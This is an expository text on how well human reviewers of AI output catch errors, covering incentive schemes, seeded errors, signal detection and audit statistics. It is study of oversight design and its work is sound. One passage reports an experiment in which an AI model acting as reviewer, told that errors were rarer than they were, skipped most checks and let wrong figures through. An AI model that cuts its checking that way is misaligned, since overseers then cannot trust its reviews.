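All five predictions were within 1.6 points. The first two were easier to get right because the AI decided more than half of the statements under those policies, and its accuracy on them was already known.

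The traffic light was a harder test of V. V predicted that people would be right 73% of the time on the lowest signal and 79% on the highest, and the actual figures were 73% and 78%. A simpler method, which assumes that people do as well with the AI's help as without it, would have predicted 61% and 74%.

V did worst at predicting how much the AI's assessments help people who make every decision. It predicted a gain of 6.2 points, but the actual gain was 3.5. The gap is partly due to participants being slightly less accurate in the second experiment, even under the same policy. The rest is probably because the assumption behind V failed. Without assessments, participants knew only that 65% of statements were true, so the prediction used V(0.65). But V(0.65) describes statements the AI was unsure about, which tend to be harder for people too.

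### What a designer gains and loses with V

A designer can use V without knowing the mean time to find an error or how much effort attention takes, because V includes the effects of effort, skill and bias. Past decisions are enough to estimate V if the people making them saw the AI's assessments and someone later established the right answers. A designer can also use V to decide whether a person should review a case at all, which the attention models don't settle.

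However, V can't explain a failure. If V is low at some x, people may not have looked, may not have recognised the error, or may have trusted their own mistaken impression, and each needs a different remedy. V also can't predict the effect of better pay, a clearer interface or less time, since any of these could change V itself. It also applies only to a single judgment with a calibrated probability attached. For the AI-written report in the running example, V would give the chance of a correct verdict on the whole report but wouldn't show whether the reviewer should spend the next minute on the table or the code.

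Agarwal and colleagues also use V to estimate accuracy with a better AI. GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model in mid-2026, classified 86.4% of a sample of the statements correctly with web access. If people saw its assessments and made every decision, V implies that accuracy would fall to 83.0%. The best policy would send 13.9% of statements to people and reach 86.7%, which is hardly better than the AI alone.

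No one has tested these figures on people working with the newer model. The calculation assumes that someone who sees confident, correct assessments all day responds to each one just as participants responded to GPT-4o's. That seems doubtful, especially since people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare. Also, of 20 apparent AI mistakes the researchers sampled, 12 came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the answer key.

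### Dearer mistakes, cheaper checks and heavier workloads

Some evidence suggests that people weigh the effort of checking against the stakes. *Counting the Bandages* cites a 2023 experimental study by Vasconcelos and colleagues that showed this. The response can be small, though, as it was when researchers raised the reward in the ball-colour task. Making checks easier doesn't always improve results either. The redesigned interface for checking a computer-use agent didn't help people catch more wrong answers.

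Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, give a simple rule for when someone will accept an AI's answer without working out their own. Let P_AI and P_H be the chances that the AI and the person are right, γ the reward for a correct answer, β the penalty for a wrong one and λ the cost of the effort. The person accepts if

$$P_{AI} \ge P_H - \frac{\lambda}{\gamma+\beta}$$

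Suppose a correct answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one costs nothing and avoiding the effort is worth 0.6 pence to the person. The last term is then 0.10, so a person who would be right 80% of the time accepts the answer of an AI that is right 70% of the time. If the reward doubles, the person accepts the AI's answer only if the AI is at most five percentage points less accurate than they are.

Their experiment paid people a bonus for solving problems themselves rather than making mistakes costlier, so it doesn't test that prediction. The 180 participants had five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted images. For each image, they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and either accepted the answer or chose their own on another screen. One group earned 6 pence per correct answer. A second earned 3 pence per correct answer, plus 3 more if they chose it themselves. A third earned 3 pence per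 correct answer, plus 6 more if they chose it themselves on an image where the AI's confidence was low.

| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus when AI unsure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted the AI's answer | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Correct answers | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Rate of choosing the AI's answer on the second screen | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |

The bonuses greatly reduced how often people accepted the AI's answer but barely changed accuracy. Holstein and colleagues report the small differences in accuracy as highly significant, with t-statistics of 5 to 6. But an ordinary comparison of group averages, with about 60 people per group and differences of a tenth of a standard deviation, would give a t-statistic of about 0.5, so chance could easily explain the differences.

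Many participants took extra steps but still accepted the AI's answer without checking it. Agreeing with the AI doesn't prove this, since someone who works honestly will often agree too, but some participants said openly that they took the extra steps for the money. Employers who pay reviewers for opening documents or writing comments should expect the same behavior.

None of these experiments varied how much work people had to review. The nearest evidence is how people's behavior changed during a session. Dell'Acqua's recruiters with the 75% AI spent 12 seconds longer than unaided recruiters on the first half of the scored applications and 8 seconds longer on the second half, with no loss of accuracy, so they may have become more efficient. But a session of 44 short applications is weak evidence about a reviewer whose queue has doubled, who may have to skip checks that would have found errors.

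### Why pay for accuracy gets expensive

Bastani and Cachon (2025) showed that paying reviewers for correct outputs, to make them care about errors, becomes very expensive as AI improves. They call this the human–AI contracting paradox. When an AI is nearly always right, a reviewer who does nothing earns almost as much as one who checks carefully.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, treat this as part of a more general problem. In a simple version of their model, a reviewer chooses an effort e between 0 and 1. This effort catches and corrects an AI error with probability e and costs the reviewer e²/2. If the AI's error rate is p and each correct output earns a bonus R, the reviewer's expected payoff is

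$$R\,[1-p(1-e)]-\frac{e^2}{2}$$

Each extra unit of effort raises the reviewer's expected pay by Rp, and the marginal cost of effort is e, so the reviewer chooses e = Rp. To get an effort of 0.5, the organisation must set R = 0.5/p.

| AI's error rate | Bonus per correct output | Expected pay per output | Errors corrected per 1,000 outputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 5 | 4.75 | 50 |
| 1% | 50 | 49.75 | 5 |
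| 0.1% | 500 | 499.75 | 0.5 |

In every row, the effort costs the reviewer only 0.125 per output. The reviewer is paid almost entirely for work the AI got right. At a 1% error rate, a reviewer who did nothing would still expect to earn 49.5.

Yin and colleagues prove that any bonus proportional to the number of correct outputs has this problem, and that expected pay rises at least as fast as 1/p. Checking only a random sample of outputs doesn't help. They show that under more complicated rules based on accuracy, pay must still grow without limit as errors disappear, though perhaps only as fast as log(1/p) if reviewers are indifferent to risk.

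These results assume that pay can't be negative. If it could, a fine of 50 per missed error would produce the same effort at a 1% error rate. The reviewer would expect to lose only 0.25 per output in fines, which a modest wage could cover, but few employers could impose such a fine.

Paying for whole batches also helps. Under the same assumptions, a bonus of about 82 for 100 outputs with no errors produces an effort of 0.5 at a 1% error rate, at an expected cost of about 0.5 per output instead of 49.75. But the organisation has to find out whether all 100 outputs are correct, and the reviewer gets no bonus for about 39% of batches despite working just as hard on them. At an error rate of 0.1%, the batch would need about 1,000 outputs to keep the cost per output the same.

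An organisation might also decide not to pay reviewers to stay vigilant. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary of Bastani and Cachon's work, the organisation could rationally delay adopting the AI, rely on it entirely and accept some failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. The organisation would do better with an AI that fails predictably, because reviewers could then concentrate on the cases where it is weak.

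### Paying for seeded errors

As a remedy, Yin and colleagues propose placing errors in a small share ρ of tasks and paying the reviewer a bonus b for each one corrected. The bonus raises expected pay by ρb per unit of effort, whatever the AI's own error rate. In the simple case, the reviewer chooses effort e = ρb. A bonus of 10 with seeded errors in 5% of tasks therefore gives an effort of 0.5, whether the AI is wrong 10% of the time or 0.1%.

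The expected bonus is 0.05 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.25 per task. At a 1% error rate, the organisation pays about 50 for each real error corrected, compared with 9,950 if it pays for correct outputs. It also has to create the seeded errors and remove any that reviewers miss before someone uses the output.

The scheme depends on reviewers not being able to tell which tasks are seeded. Suppose they can recognise half of the seeded errors at a glance. They will work hard on those and assume the remaining tasks are less likely to pay. Only 2.6% of the remaining tasks are seeded, so effort on them falls to 0.26. Reviewers would catch 26% of real errors but 63% of seeded ones, so the organisation might think the scheme was working well.

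The safest errors to seed are real mistakes the AI made in the past, with corrections already on file. Spotting one should require the checking that the organisation wants. But there may not be enough of them, and reviewers who share notes may remember them. Made-up errors are easier to produce in quantity but can look unnatural. If the AI usually makes subtle reasoning mistakes and the seeded errors are all wrong digits, reviewers will learn to look for wrong digits. Yin and colleagues think an imperfect match matters less when finding an error takes much more work than fixing it, as in proofreading. That is reassuring only if the search that finds seeded errors would also find real ones.

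In the model, a reviewer earns the bonus by supplying the right answer. If reviewers instead only accepted or rejected outputs, they could collect every bonus by rejecting everything, so the organisation would also have to penalise them for rejecting correct ones.

Yin and colleagues have tested the scheme only in simulations, not on people. It cut the labelling budget needed for a given precision by about 80% on survey data and 70% on protein data. The simulated reviewers choose their effort by the model's formula, so these savings don't show how real reviewers would respond.

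### Predictions without a direct test on people

The experiments on recruiters and fact-checkers don't show whether missed errors stay constant or rise as AI improves. A direct test would give reviewers AIs with different error rates, tell them the rates, and count missed errors separately from false alarms. It would need enough error rates to show whether checking time falls with the logarithm of the error rate, as the exponential law predicts. To test the effect of over-trust, researchers would have to tell some reviewers that the AI is more accurate than it is.

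*Counting the Bandages* reports a test of this kind with an AI model as the reviewer. The reviewer mostly checked everything or nothing, and it checked more when told that the AI writing the briefs made more errors. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they really were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. Over-trust made its reviews faster and less accurate, as the search model predicts. The result is not direct evidence about people, since the reviewer was a single AI model whose prompt stated the costs of checking and of missing an error.

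## Separating errors not looked at from errors not noticed

Experiments on missed errors usually can't show whether reviewers never looked at the error, looked at it without recognising it, or recognised it and let it pass. Telling these apart requires either data beyond the reviewers' verdicts or stronger assumptions.

### What the verdicts can show

Suppose an organisation seeds N errors and reviewers catch k of them. The likelihood of that result is its probability under given values of the unknown rates. The chance of catching each error is the product of the examination, recognition and reporting rates, so

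$$L(e,r,q) \propto (erq)^k\,(1-erq)^{N-k}$$

The chance of missing an error is the sum of three terms, one for each way of missing it:

$$1-erq = (1-e) + e(1-r) + er(1-q)$$

The likelihood contains only this sum and is highest wherever the product erq equals k/N, so it can't distinguish a competent but hurried reviewer from a thorough novice if both catch 42% of errors. Seeding another million errors would give a very precise estimate of the product but still not determine the separate rates.

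A log of opened parts breaks the tie. If n of the seeded errors were in parts that reviewers opened, and reviewers catch nothing in unopened parts, the likelihood becomes

$$L \propto e^n(1-e)^{N-n} \times (rq)^k(1-rq)^{n-k}$$

The data now identify e and rq separately, as long as opening a part amounts to examining it. Without a log of which parts the reviewer opened, or where opening a part is weak evidence of examining it, the analyst needs another source of information.

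### Changing what reviewers examine

One source is an intervention that changes the examination rate and nothing else. Suppose the interface makes a random half of reviewers open the table before they can give a verdict. They catch 70% of seeded errors in it, while the other half, who review as usual, catch 42%. Forced opening sets e to 1, so the 70% is an estimate of rq, and

$$e = \frac{0.42}{0.70} = 0.60$$

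The experiment has to be fairly large. With 100 independent seeded errors in each group, the 95% interval for e runs from about 46% to 78%. With 1,000 in each, it runs from 55% to 65%.

The calculation assumes that people read a part the same way whether they chose to open it or were forced to. Reviewers who resent the extra step may click through it. If they catch only 50% of errors that way, the estimate of e rises to 84%, though the true figure is still 60%. Forcing reviewers to open the table can also warn them that something is wrong with it. If that raises detection to 84%, the estimate falls to 50%.

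Even without either reaction, reviewers may choose to open the parts they understand. Suppose half of all tables are easy, with 90% of errors recognisable, and half are hard, with 50% recognisable. Reviewers open 80% of the easy tables and 40% of the hard ones, or 60% overall. They catch 46% of errors in ordinary review and 70% under forced opening. Dividing 46% by 70% gives an estimate of 66%, which is how often reviewers examine the errors they can recognise, not how often they open tables. Analysing easy and hard tables separately would correct the estimate.

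The false-alarm rate is a partial check on whether forcing changes only how often reviewers examine tables. If it does, and reviewers normally open correct tables as often as faulty ones, false alarms should rise in the same proportion as catches, for instance from 6% to 10%. A much larger rise would suggest that forcing has made reviewers more suspicious.

Randomising the order of the parts is less intrusive but less informative, because it gives only the ratio between examination rates and bounds on each. If reviewers catch 56% of errors in the table when it comes first and 28% when it comes last, they examine it twice as often when it comes first, assuming they recognise errors equally well in both positions. They therefore examine it between 28% and 50% of the time when it comes last, because they must examine it to catch errors and can't examine it more than 100% of the time when it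 comes first. Order can also affect recognition, however, because reviewers reach the last part tired and with expectations formed by the earlier ones.

Florida gave its restaurant inspectors a handheld device that reminds them of about 1,000 potential violations. *Inspection Technology, Detection and Compliance* (Lee and Jin, 2014) found that this small change made a substantial difference to inspection results. A checklist might similarly change what reviewers of AI output examine. But a reminder also tells people what counts as a violation, which could make them better at recognising errors, so it wouldn't isolate the effect of examining more.

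To separate recognition from reporting, which neither forcing nor reordering does, the organisation could privately ask reviewers what they noticed before telling them whether there was an error. Suppose that with the table forced open, 70% report the error and another 10% approve the report but mention the error when asked. Then r is 0.80 and q is 0.70/0.80, or 0.875. With e at 0.60, the product is again 0.42. However, some reviewers won't admit that they let an error pass, and others will notice it only because they were asked.

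### Models with one observed outcome

Without an experiment, an econometrician might try to separate the stages with a statistical model. In 1980 Dale Poirier studied pairs of yes-or-no outcomes where the analyst sees only whether both were yes. In review, the outcomes could be whether the reviewer examined the faulty part and whether they would recognise the error if they did.

Poirier's model is a probit, which means that each outcome is a "yes" when a score plus normally distributed noise is above zero. The score for examination might depend on where the part appears, and the score for recognition on the reviewer's training. If x₁β₁ and x₂β₂ are the scores and ρ is the correlation between the two noise terms, then

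$$P(\text{caught}) = \Phi_2(x_1\beta_1,\; x_2\beta_2;\; \rho)$$

Φ₂ is the probability that two standard normal variables with correlation ρ both fall below the given values. If ρ is zero, this probability is the examination rate times the recognition rate. *Identification in multivariate partial observability probit* (Poirier, 2014) extends the idea to more than two outcomes, which would allow a reporting stage to be added.

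The model works best when some variable affects only examination and another affects only recognition. According to the Stata manual entry for *bivariate probit with partial observability*, the model is particularly hard to estimate if the same variables appear in both equations, and the data may not identify its parameters at all. One reason is that swapping the two sets of coefficients leaves every predicted probability unchanged, so the analyst might find two stages without knowing which is examination and which is recognition.

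Even with suitable variables, the overall levels of the estimated examination and recognition rates depend on the assumed curve. Suppose reviewers catch 35%, 59% and 68% of errors as a part moves from the bottom of the page to the middle and then the top. If the examination score rises by one unit at each step, a probit can fit these figures with examination rates of 50%, 84% and 98% and a recognition rate of 70%. If instead a fifth of reviewers never open the part, wherever it appears, examination rates of 40%, 67% and 78% and a recognition rate of 87.5% produce the same results. The probit excludes this second explanation only because its curve has to approach 100%.

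*Detection Controlled Estimation* (Feinstein, 1990) uses a similar structure for inspections. One equation describes whether a violation occurs, and another describes whether the inspector detects it, given that it occurred. The probability of a recorded violation is again the product of the two probabilities. For ordinary AI outputs, with no seeded errors, the equations would describe whether the AI made an error and whether the reviewer caught it.

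Suppose an organisation assigns outputs to two reviewers at random. One finds errors in 6% of outputs and the other in 3%. If every reported error is real, the second reviewer's detection rate is half the first's. The AI's error rate could be 6%, with the first reviewer catching everything, or 10%, with the first reviewer catching 60%. To distinguish these cases, the model relies on either its assumed curve or a reviewer who misses almost nothing. The simplest version also treats detection as all or nothing, although later work on tax audits allows for an examiner finding only part of what a taxpayer has hidden.

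Inspectors can change what they inspect, which undermines the separation between the two equations. In Florida's restaurant data for 2003 to 2010, inspectors new to a restaurant reported 27% more violations than those returning to it. Jin and Lee, in *A Tale of Repetition*, attribute the gap partly to greater attention on a first visit and partly to restaurants adapting to their usual inspector's tastes and strictness. If attention explained the whole gap, returning inspectors would be catching only 79% (1/1.27) of what new ones catch. An AI system that learns from one reviewer's corrections could also adapt to that reviewer, so rotating reviewers would change more than attention.

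### Inferring attention from choices among options

Economists who study consumers face a related problem, since a shopper who doesn't buy a product may have disliked it or never seen it. Their models apply most directly when a reviewer picks one of several AI drafts.

In the model that Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*, propose, a person notices each option a with a fixed probability γ(a) and picks the best option they have noticed. If they notice none, they choose none. An option's chance of selection is therefore the chance that they notice it and miss everything better:

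$$P(a) = \gamma(a)\prod_{b \text{ better than } a}[1-\gamma(b)]$$

Suppose a reviewer prefers draft A to B and B to C, and considers them with probabilities 0.3, 0.9 and 0.5.

| Drafts offered | Chooses A | Chooses B | Chooses C | Chooses none |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C | 30% | 63% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| A, B | 30% | 63% | – | 7% |
| A, C | 30% | – | 35% | 35% |
| B, C | – | 90% | 5% | 5% |

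The reviewer chooses draft B about twice as often as draft A, but prefers A. An option's share of choices never depends on worse options, so if removing one draft changes the other's share, the removed draft must be the preferred one. Removing A raises B's share from 63% to 90%, whereas removing B leaves A's share at 30%.

The last column is enough to recover the attention given to A:

$$\gamma(A) = 1-\sqrt{\frac{P(\text{none}\mid A,B)\,P(\text{none}\mid A,C)}{P(\text{none}\mid B,C)}} = 1-\sqrt{\frac{0.07 \times 0.35}{0.05}} = 0.3$$

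The formula depends on the reviewer choosing none of the drafts only after overlooking all of them, so it fails if a reviewer reads them all and rejects them. Manzini and Mariotti's proof for the whole model uses choices from every possible menu, and ten drafts give 1,023 non-empty menus. They also assume that attention to an option doesn't depend on which other options are available. That assumption fits a shopper who knows only some brands better than it fits a reviewer with ten minutes, who will surely be less likely to read any given draft when there are more of them.

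The method in *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?* (Abaluck and Adams-Prassl, 2021) needs changes in prices instead of changes in the menu. In one of the paper's models, people take a default option without thinking unless it becomes bad enough to get their attention. Suppose a coding agent proposes to run a job on one server and lists another as an alternative, with a price for each. At first, 20% of users pick the alternative. That share rises to 21% if the alternative becomes a dollar cheaper, but to 22.3% if the default becomes a dollar more expensive instead.

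Someone who compares both servers should respond identically to these two changes, because the price difference is the same. The extra response to the default's price must therefore come from more people making the comparison. Their share has risen by a factor of 22.3/21, or about 6%, perhaps from 50% to 53%. As with random order, the method gives only a ratio. To find the share itself, the analyst needs either a default price so high that everyone compares, which serves the same purpose as forcing a part open, or an assumed logit curve for attention, in which case two default prices are enough.

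Abaluck and Adams-Prassl tested a related limited-consideration model, in which each option has its own chance of being noticed, on 149 Yale students. Each student made 50 choices from random subsets of ten shop items at random prices. The computer was more likely to show an item when its price was higher. An ordinary logit model that assumed students had seen all ten items put the effect of price on utility at −0.05, compared with −0.17 for a model fitted using only the items shown. Without data on which items were shown, the limited-consideration model gave −0.20 or −0.16, depending on the fitting method. Its estimates of how price affected an item's chance of appearing were 0.14 and 0.13, close to the true 0.15.

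The researchers used the model's own rule to generate the students' "attention", so the experiment shows that the method can detect missing options, but not that people's attention follows such a rule when everything is on the screen. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl also point out that the method can't detect rational inattention when options look alike beforehand, because a rationally inattentive person then makes the same symmetric choices as someone who is fully attentive.

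The method is also hard to apply when reviewers can only approve or reject, because there may be no attribute like price that the analyst can vary for both options. And it assumes that whatever else makes people pay attention is unrelated to their preferences. A reviewer who cares about security probably violates this assumption, since they will both look for security flaws and mind them more.

### Skill and the threshold for rejecting

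A reviewer can also miss errors because they demand strong evidence before rejecting anything. Signal detection theory separates this tendency from the ability to tell good outputs from bad ones. It assumes that each output seems suspicious to the reviewer to some degree. The level of suspicion follows a normal distribution for good outputs and the same distribution shifted upwards for bad ones. The reviewer rejects any output whose level of suspicion exceeds a threshold.

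The size of the shift, in standard deviations, is the sensitivity d′ (unrelated to the detection rate d). The criterion c gives the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two distributions. Both follow from the hit rate H, the share of bad outputs that the reviewer rejects, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of good outputs that they reject:

$$d' = z(H)-z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}[z(H)+z(F)]$$

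Here z converts a probability into the matching point on a standard normal curve. For a reviewer who rejects 70% of bad outputs and 10% of good ones, z(H) is 0.52 and z(F) is −1.28, so d′ is 1.81 and c is 0.38. The positive c means that the reviewer leans towards accepting. A colleague who rejects 42% of bad outputs and 2.2% of good ones has the same d′, and so can tell good from bad equally well, but has a c of 1.11, and so needs stronger evidence before rejecting an output.

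The measured d′ can depend heavily on which reviewer action counts as a rejection. For the experts who checked AI ratings of teaching videos in *EduPanel*, d′ is 1.13 if a low agreement score counts as a rejection, but only 0.15 if a change to their own rating does.

A high threshold for rejecting outputs can be the best choice. Suppose a reviewer has a d′ of 1, the AI is right 90% of the time, and wrong acceptances and wrong rejections are equally bad. The best threshold then catches only 4.5% of errors and gives an accuracy of 90.1%, compared with 90% from accepting everything. If a wrong acceptance is ten times as bad as a wrong rejection, the best threshold for the same reviewer catches 73% of errors but also rejects 35% of good outputs.

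Signal detection theory doesn't separate examination from recognition either. If the reviewer with a d′ of 1.81 examines only 60% of parts and accepts the others unread, their hit rate falls from 70% to 42% and their false-alarm rate from 10% to 6%. The formulas then give a d′ of 1.35 and a c of 0.88. The reviewer looks less skilled and more lenient, although their skill and threshold haven't changed on the parts they read. Where skipping is common, an analyst should calculate d′ only for parts that the reviewer examined.

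### Radiologists with comparable patients

Most organisations don't know the hit and false-alarm rates of their reviewers, because no one establishes the truth about every output. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, had this problem when studying radiologists who read chest X-rays for pneumonia in US veterans' hospitals. They could see how often each radiologist diagnosed pneumonia, and could estimate how often each one missed it from patients who received no diagnosis at first but received one within the next ten days. They couldn't see which of the original diagnoses were wrong.

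Moving patients from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th would raise the chance of a diagnosis from 8.9% to 12.3%. Moving them from the 10th to the 90th percentile of miss rates would raise the chance of a missed case from 0.2% to 1.8%. Radiologists who diagnosed more patients also missed more cases. If they were equally skilled and differed only in their thresholds for diagnosis, those who diagnosed more would have missed fewer, so they must have differed in skill.

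The same reasoning applies to reviewers if an organisation assigns outputs at random and audits only the accepted ones. Let p be the AI's error rate, R the share of outputs a reviewer rejects and M the share that are faulty but accepted. The share that are faulty and rejected is then p − M, so the remaining rejections, R − (p − M), are false alarms. Here are two reviewers under two possible error rates.

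| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rejected, share of all outputs | 20% | 26% |
| Faulty but accepted, share of all outputs | 4% | 6% |
| Hit and false-alarm rates if p = 10% | 60% and 16% | 40% and 24% |
| Hit and false-alarm rates if p = 15% | 73% and 11% | 60% and 20% |

Reviewer B catches fewer errors and rejects more good work under both error rates, so B is less skilled. The exact rates depend on p, which is one reason Chan and colleagues say that skill and preferences may be only partially identified. To get single estimates, they add a model with normally distributed signals. In this model, skill accounts for 39% of the variation in diagnoses. The estimates also suggest that radiologists consider a miss worse than a false alarm, so the less skilled ones set a lower threshold for diagnosing pneumonia to avoid misses.

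The result depends on quasi-random assignment, meaning that within a hospital and period, X-rays are assigned to radiologists almost by chance. Each radiologist's patients should then be equally likely to have pneumonia. Radiologists with sicker patients would both diagnose and miss more cases, even with average skill. In many organisations, the best reviewers get the hardest outputs, which would make them look worse than they are.

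Skill, in Chan and colleagues' sense, includes looking at the image as well as recognising what it shows. A radiologist who skips part of the image and one who studies all of it without recognising the pneumonia would both count as less skilled.

### Signal detection in AI oversight

Researchers have recently begun to apply signal detection theory to people who oversee AI. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring as a signal detection task and divides it into whether the relevant cues are accessible, whether the overseer detects them and how the overseer interprets them. These steps resemble the stages used here, but the paper provides a framework for designing oversight and does not estimate the rates.

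*Beyond AI advice* (2026) models advice-taking as a task of distinguishing correct advice from incorrect advice. When the person and the AI are about equally accurate, the person does best with a neutral threshold for accepting advice. When the AI is more accurate, the person does better by accepting more of its advice. The same threshold can therefore lead a person to accept too much advice from one AI and too little from another.

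An AI can change people's thresholds, meaning how much evidence they consider sufficient, without much effect on their overall performance. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) contrasts systems that recommend an answer with systems that help people evaluate hypotheses. When the AI makes recommendations, an analyst's threshold depends on whether it reports a match. When it helps evaluate hypotheses instead, thresholds stay close to those of people working without AI. An organisation that compared only accuracy could overlook this difference.

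The most detailed recent experiment used AI models as the overseers, so it isn't evidence about people. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models judge restaurant recommendations, some with planted errors, and varied how elaborately an accompanying trace described checking them. The overseers caught 99.3% of errors without a trace and 100% with the most detailed one, but each step up in detail raised the odds of rejecting a correct recommendation by about 44%. In the most affected model, the false alarm rate rose from 58% to 96%, while the two frontier models hardly changed. The overseers were always shown the review that exposed each error, so the experiment mostly concerns their threshold for rejecting a recommendation. Repeating it with people, and putting the evidence behind a link in some cases, would show whether a long trace also makes reviewers check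 the evidence less often.

### Which data identify which quantities

The rates in this table are for one type of error and one group of reviewers.

| Available data | What they identify | Main assumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors caught in ordinary outputs | Error rate × detection rate | Every reported error is real |
| Verdicts on seeded errors | Detection rate, e × r × q | Seeded errors resemble real ones |
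| Seeded errors, with parts in random order | Ratio of examination rates between positions | Order doesn't affect recognition or reporting |
| Seeded errors, with a part forced open at random | e, and r × q | Forced reading equals chosen reading |
| Seeded errors and a log of opened parts | e, and r × q | Opening a part means examining it |
| Either of the previous two, plus private questions about what reviewers noticed | e, r and q | Reviewers answer honestly and the question doesn't prompt them |
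| Caught errors, with variables that affect only one stage | Relative rates, and their levels if the assumed curve is right | No variable affects a stage from which the model excludes it |
| Choices from many sets of drafts, including "none" | Attention to each draft and the order of preference | Attention to a draft doesn't depend on the others |
| Choices as the prices of a default and its alternatives vary | Changes in attention, and its level if some price makes everyone compare | Attentive people respond only to price differences |
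| Hit and false-alarm rates | d′ and c | Normal distributions with equal spread, and no skipped parts |
| Random assignment, with audits of accepted outputs only | Hit and false-alarm rates for any given error rate | Reviewers receive equally error-prone outputs |
| Random audits of both accepted and rejected outputs | Error rate, hit rate and false-alarm rate | The auditor finds the truth |

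## Estimating how many errors reviewers miss

A count of only the errors reviewers catch, or only those they miss, doesn't show what share they miss. *Flow-by-Flow* cites an estimate that about one in twenty papers accepted at two computing conferences in 2025 contained at least two references that an AI had probably invented. Peer reviewers let those references through, but the estimate leaves out any papers they rejected after spotting invented references.

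Calculating a detection rate requires the number of errors reviewers caught and the number they missed in the same outputs. An organisation can estimate the rate by rechecking a sample of the work, comparing two reviewers who read the same output, or planting errors and counting how many are caught. All three methods can give wrong estimates when reviewers look more carefully in some places than in others.

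### Rechecking accepted outputs

Suppose reviewers flag 100 of 1,000 AI-written reports as faulty and accept the other 900. An independent checker rechecks all the flagged reports and a random 150 of the accepted ones.

| | Flagged | Accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reports | 100 | 900 |
| Rechecked | 100 | 150 |
| Faulty on recheck | 40 | 10 |
| Correct on recheck | 60 | 140 |
| Estimated faulty in the whole group | 40 | 60 |
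| Estimated correct in the whole group | 60 | 840 |

The checker examined every report that reviewers had flagged but only one in six of those they had accepted, and found 40 faulty reports among the flagged and 10 among the accepted. Each faulty report in the accepted sample represents about six, so reviewers missed about 60 and their detection rate was about 40%. Without this correction, the rate would appear to be 80% (40 out of 50), and if the checker had examined only flagged reports, it would appear to be 100%. The false-alarm rate needs the same correction, which lowers it from 30% (60 out of 200) to about 6.7% (60 out of about 900).

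Statisticians call this verification bias. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the correction in 1983 for medical tests, because doctors follow up positive results more often than negative ones. If N_F and N_A are the numbers of flagged and accepted outputs, and p_F and p_A are the shares that turn out to be faulty on recheck, the corrected detection rate is

$$\hat d = \frac{N_F\,p_F}{N_F\,p_F + N_A\,p_A} = \frac{100 \times 0.40}{100 \times 0.40 + 900 \times 0.067} = 0.40$$

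The estimate is imprecise because the accepted sample contained only ten faulty reports. A 95% interval for p_A runs from about 3% to 12%, which puts the detection rate between 27% and 58%.

The correction also assumes that the checker picks accepted reports at random. If the checker instead picks reports that customers complained about, the sample will contain too many faulty ones, and multiplying by six will overestimate the number missed.

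A log of what reviewers opened can make the sample more efficient. Suppose reviewers never opened the table in 300 of the 900 accepted reports, and 15% of those reports are faulty, compared with 2.5% of the other 600. The checker should take about 80 of the 150 rechecks from the 300 reports with unopened tables, estimate the missed errors in each group separately, and add the two estimates. This reduces the standard error of the estimated total by about a tenth without any extra rechecks.

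### How many clean outputs an audit needs

If the AI is good, an audit of accepted outputs may find no errors at all. When a share q of the outputs are faulty, the chance that n randomly chosen ones are all correct is (1 − q)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below q, the organisation needs a sample large enough to bring that chance down to 5%:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)} \approx \frac{3}{q}$$

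| Error rate to rule out | Clean outputs needed |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

*Counting the Bandages* uses this rule to require 352 error-free drafts before a reviewer can stop checking. An organisation that wants to allow for one error in the sample needs about 4.7/q outputs instead, where q is the error rate it wants to rule out. For an error rate of 1%, it needs 473 outputs.

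The rule assumes that the auditor finds every error. If the auditor finds only 80% of them, 299 apparently clean outputs rule out an error rate of 1.25%, not 1%. Auditors may also find a smaller share of errors than the original reviewers did, because the reviewers have already removed some errors, including most of the obvious ones, and the rest are rarer and harder to find.

Estimates of missed errors also depend on what auditors know beforehand. When radiologists review old scans from patients later found to have cancer, the share of cancers they classify as missed depends on whether they know about the later diagnosis. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) reports that such estimates range from 10% to 35%.

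A clean audit is only weak evidence that the reviewers catch errors. If the AI's error rate is 0.5%, the accepted outputs will have an error rate below 1% even if nobody has reviewed them.

### Comparing two reviewers

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and then seeing how many of the next catch have marks. The same method, called capture–recapture, can estimate the number of errors in a document that two people review independently.

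Suppose one reviewer finds 30 errors and another finds 24, including 18 that the first reviewer also found. The second reviewer found 18 of the first one's 30 errors, or 60%. If that is their detection rate for all errors, the 24 they found are 60% of the total, so there are 40 errors:

$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{30 \times 24}{18} = 40$$

One reviewer found n₁ = 30 errors and the other found n₂ = 24, including m = 18 that both found. Together they found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different errors. The estimated total is about 40, so about 4 remain. The 95% interval for the total extends to about 45, which would leave about 9.

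The method needs no planted errors and no third person who knows the truth. But it assumes that the errors one reviewer finds are no easier for the other to find than the rest, which is rarely true of documents. Suppose a report contains 40 easy errors, which each reviewer finds 90% of the time, and 40 hard ones, which each finds 10% of the time. On average, each reviewer finds 40 errors, 32.8 of which the other also finds.

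| | Estimate | Truth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors in the report | 49 | 80 |
| Each reviewer's detection rate | 82% | 50% |
| Errors that neither reviewer found | 2 | 33 |

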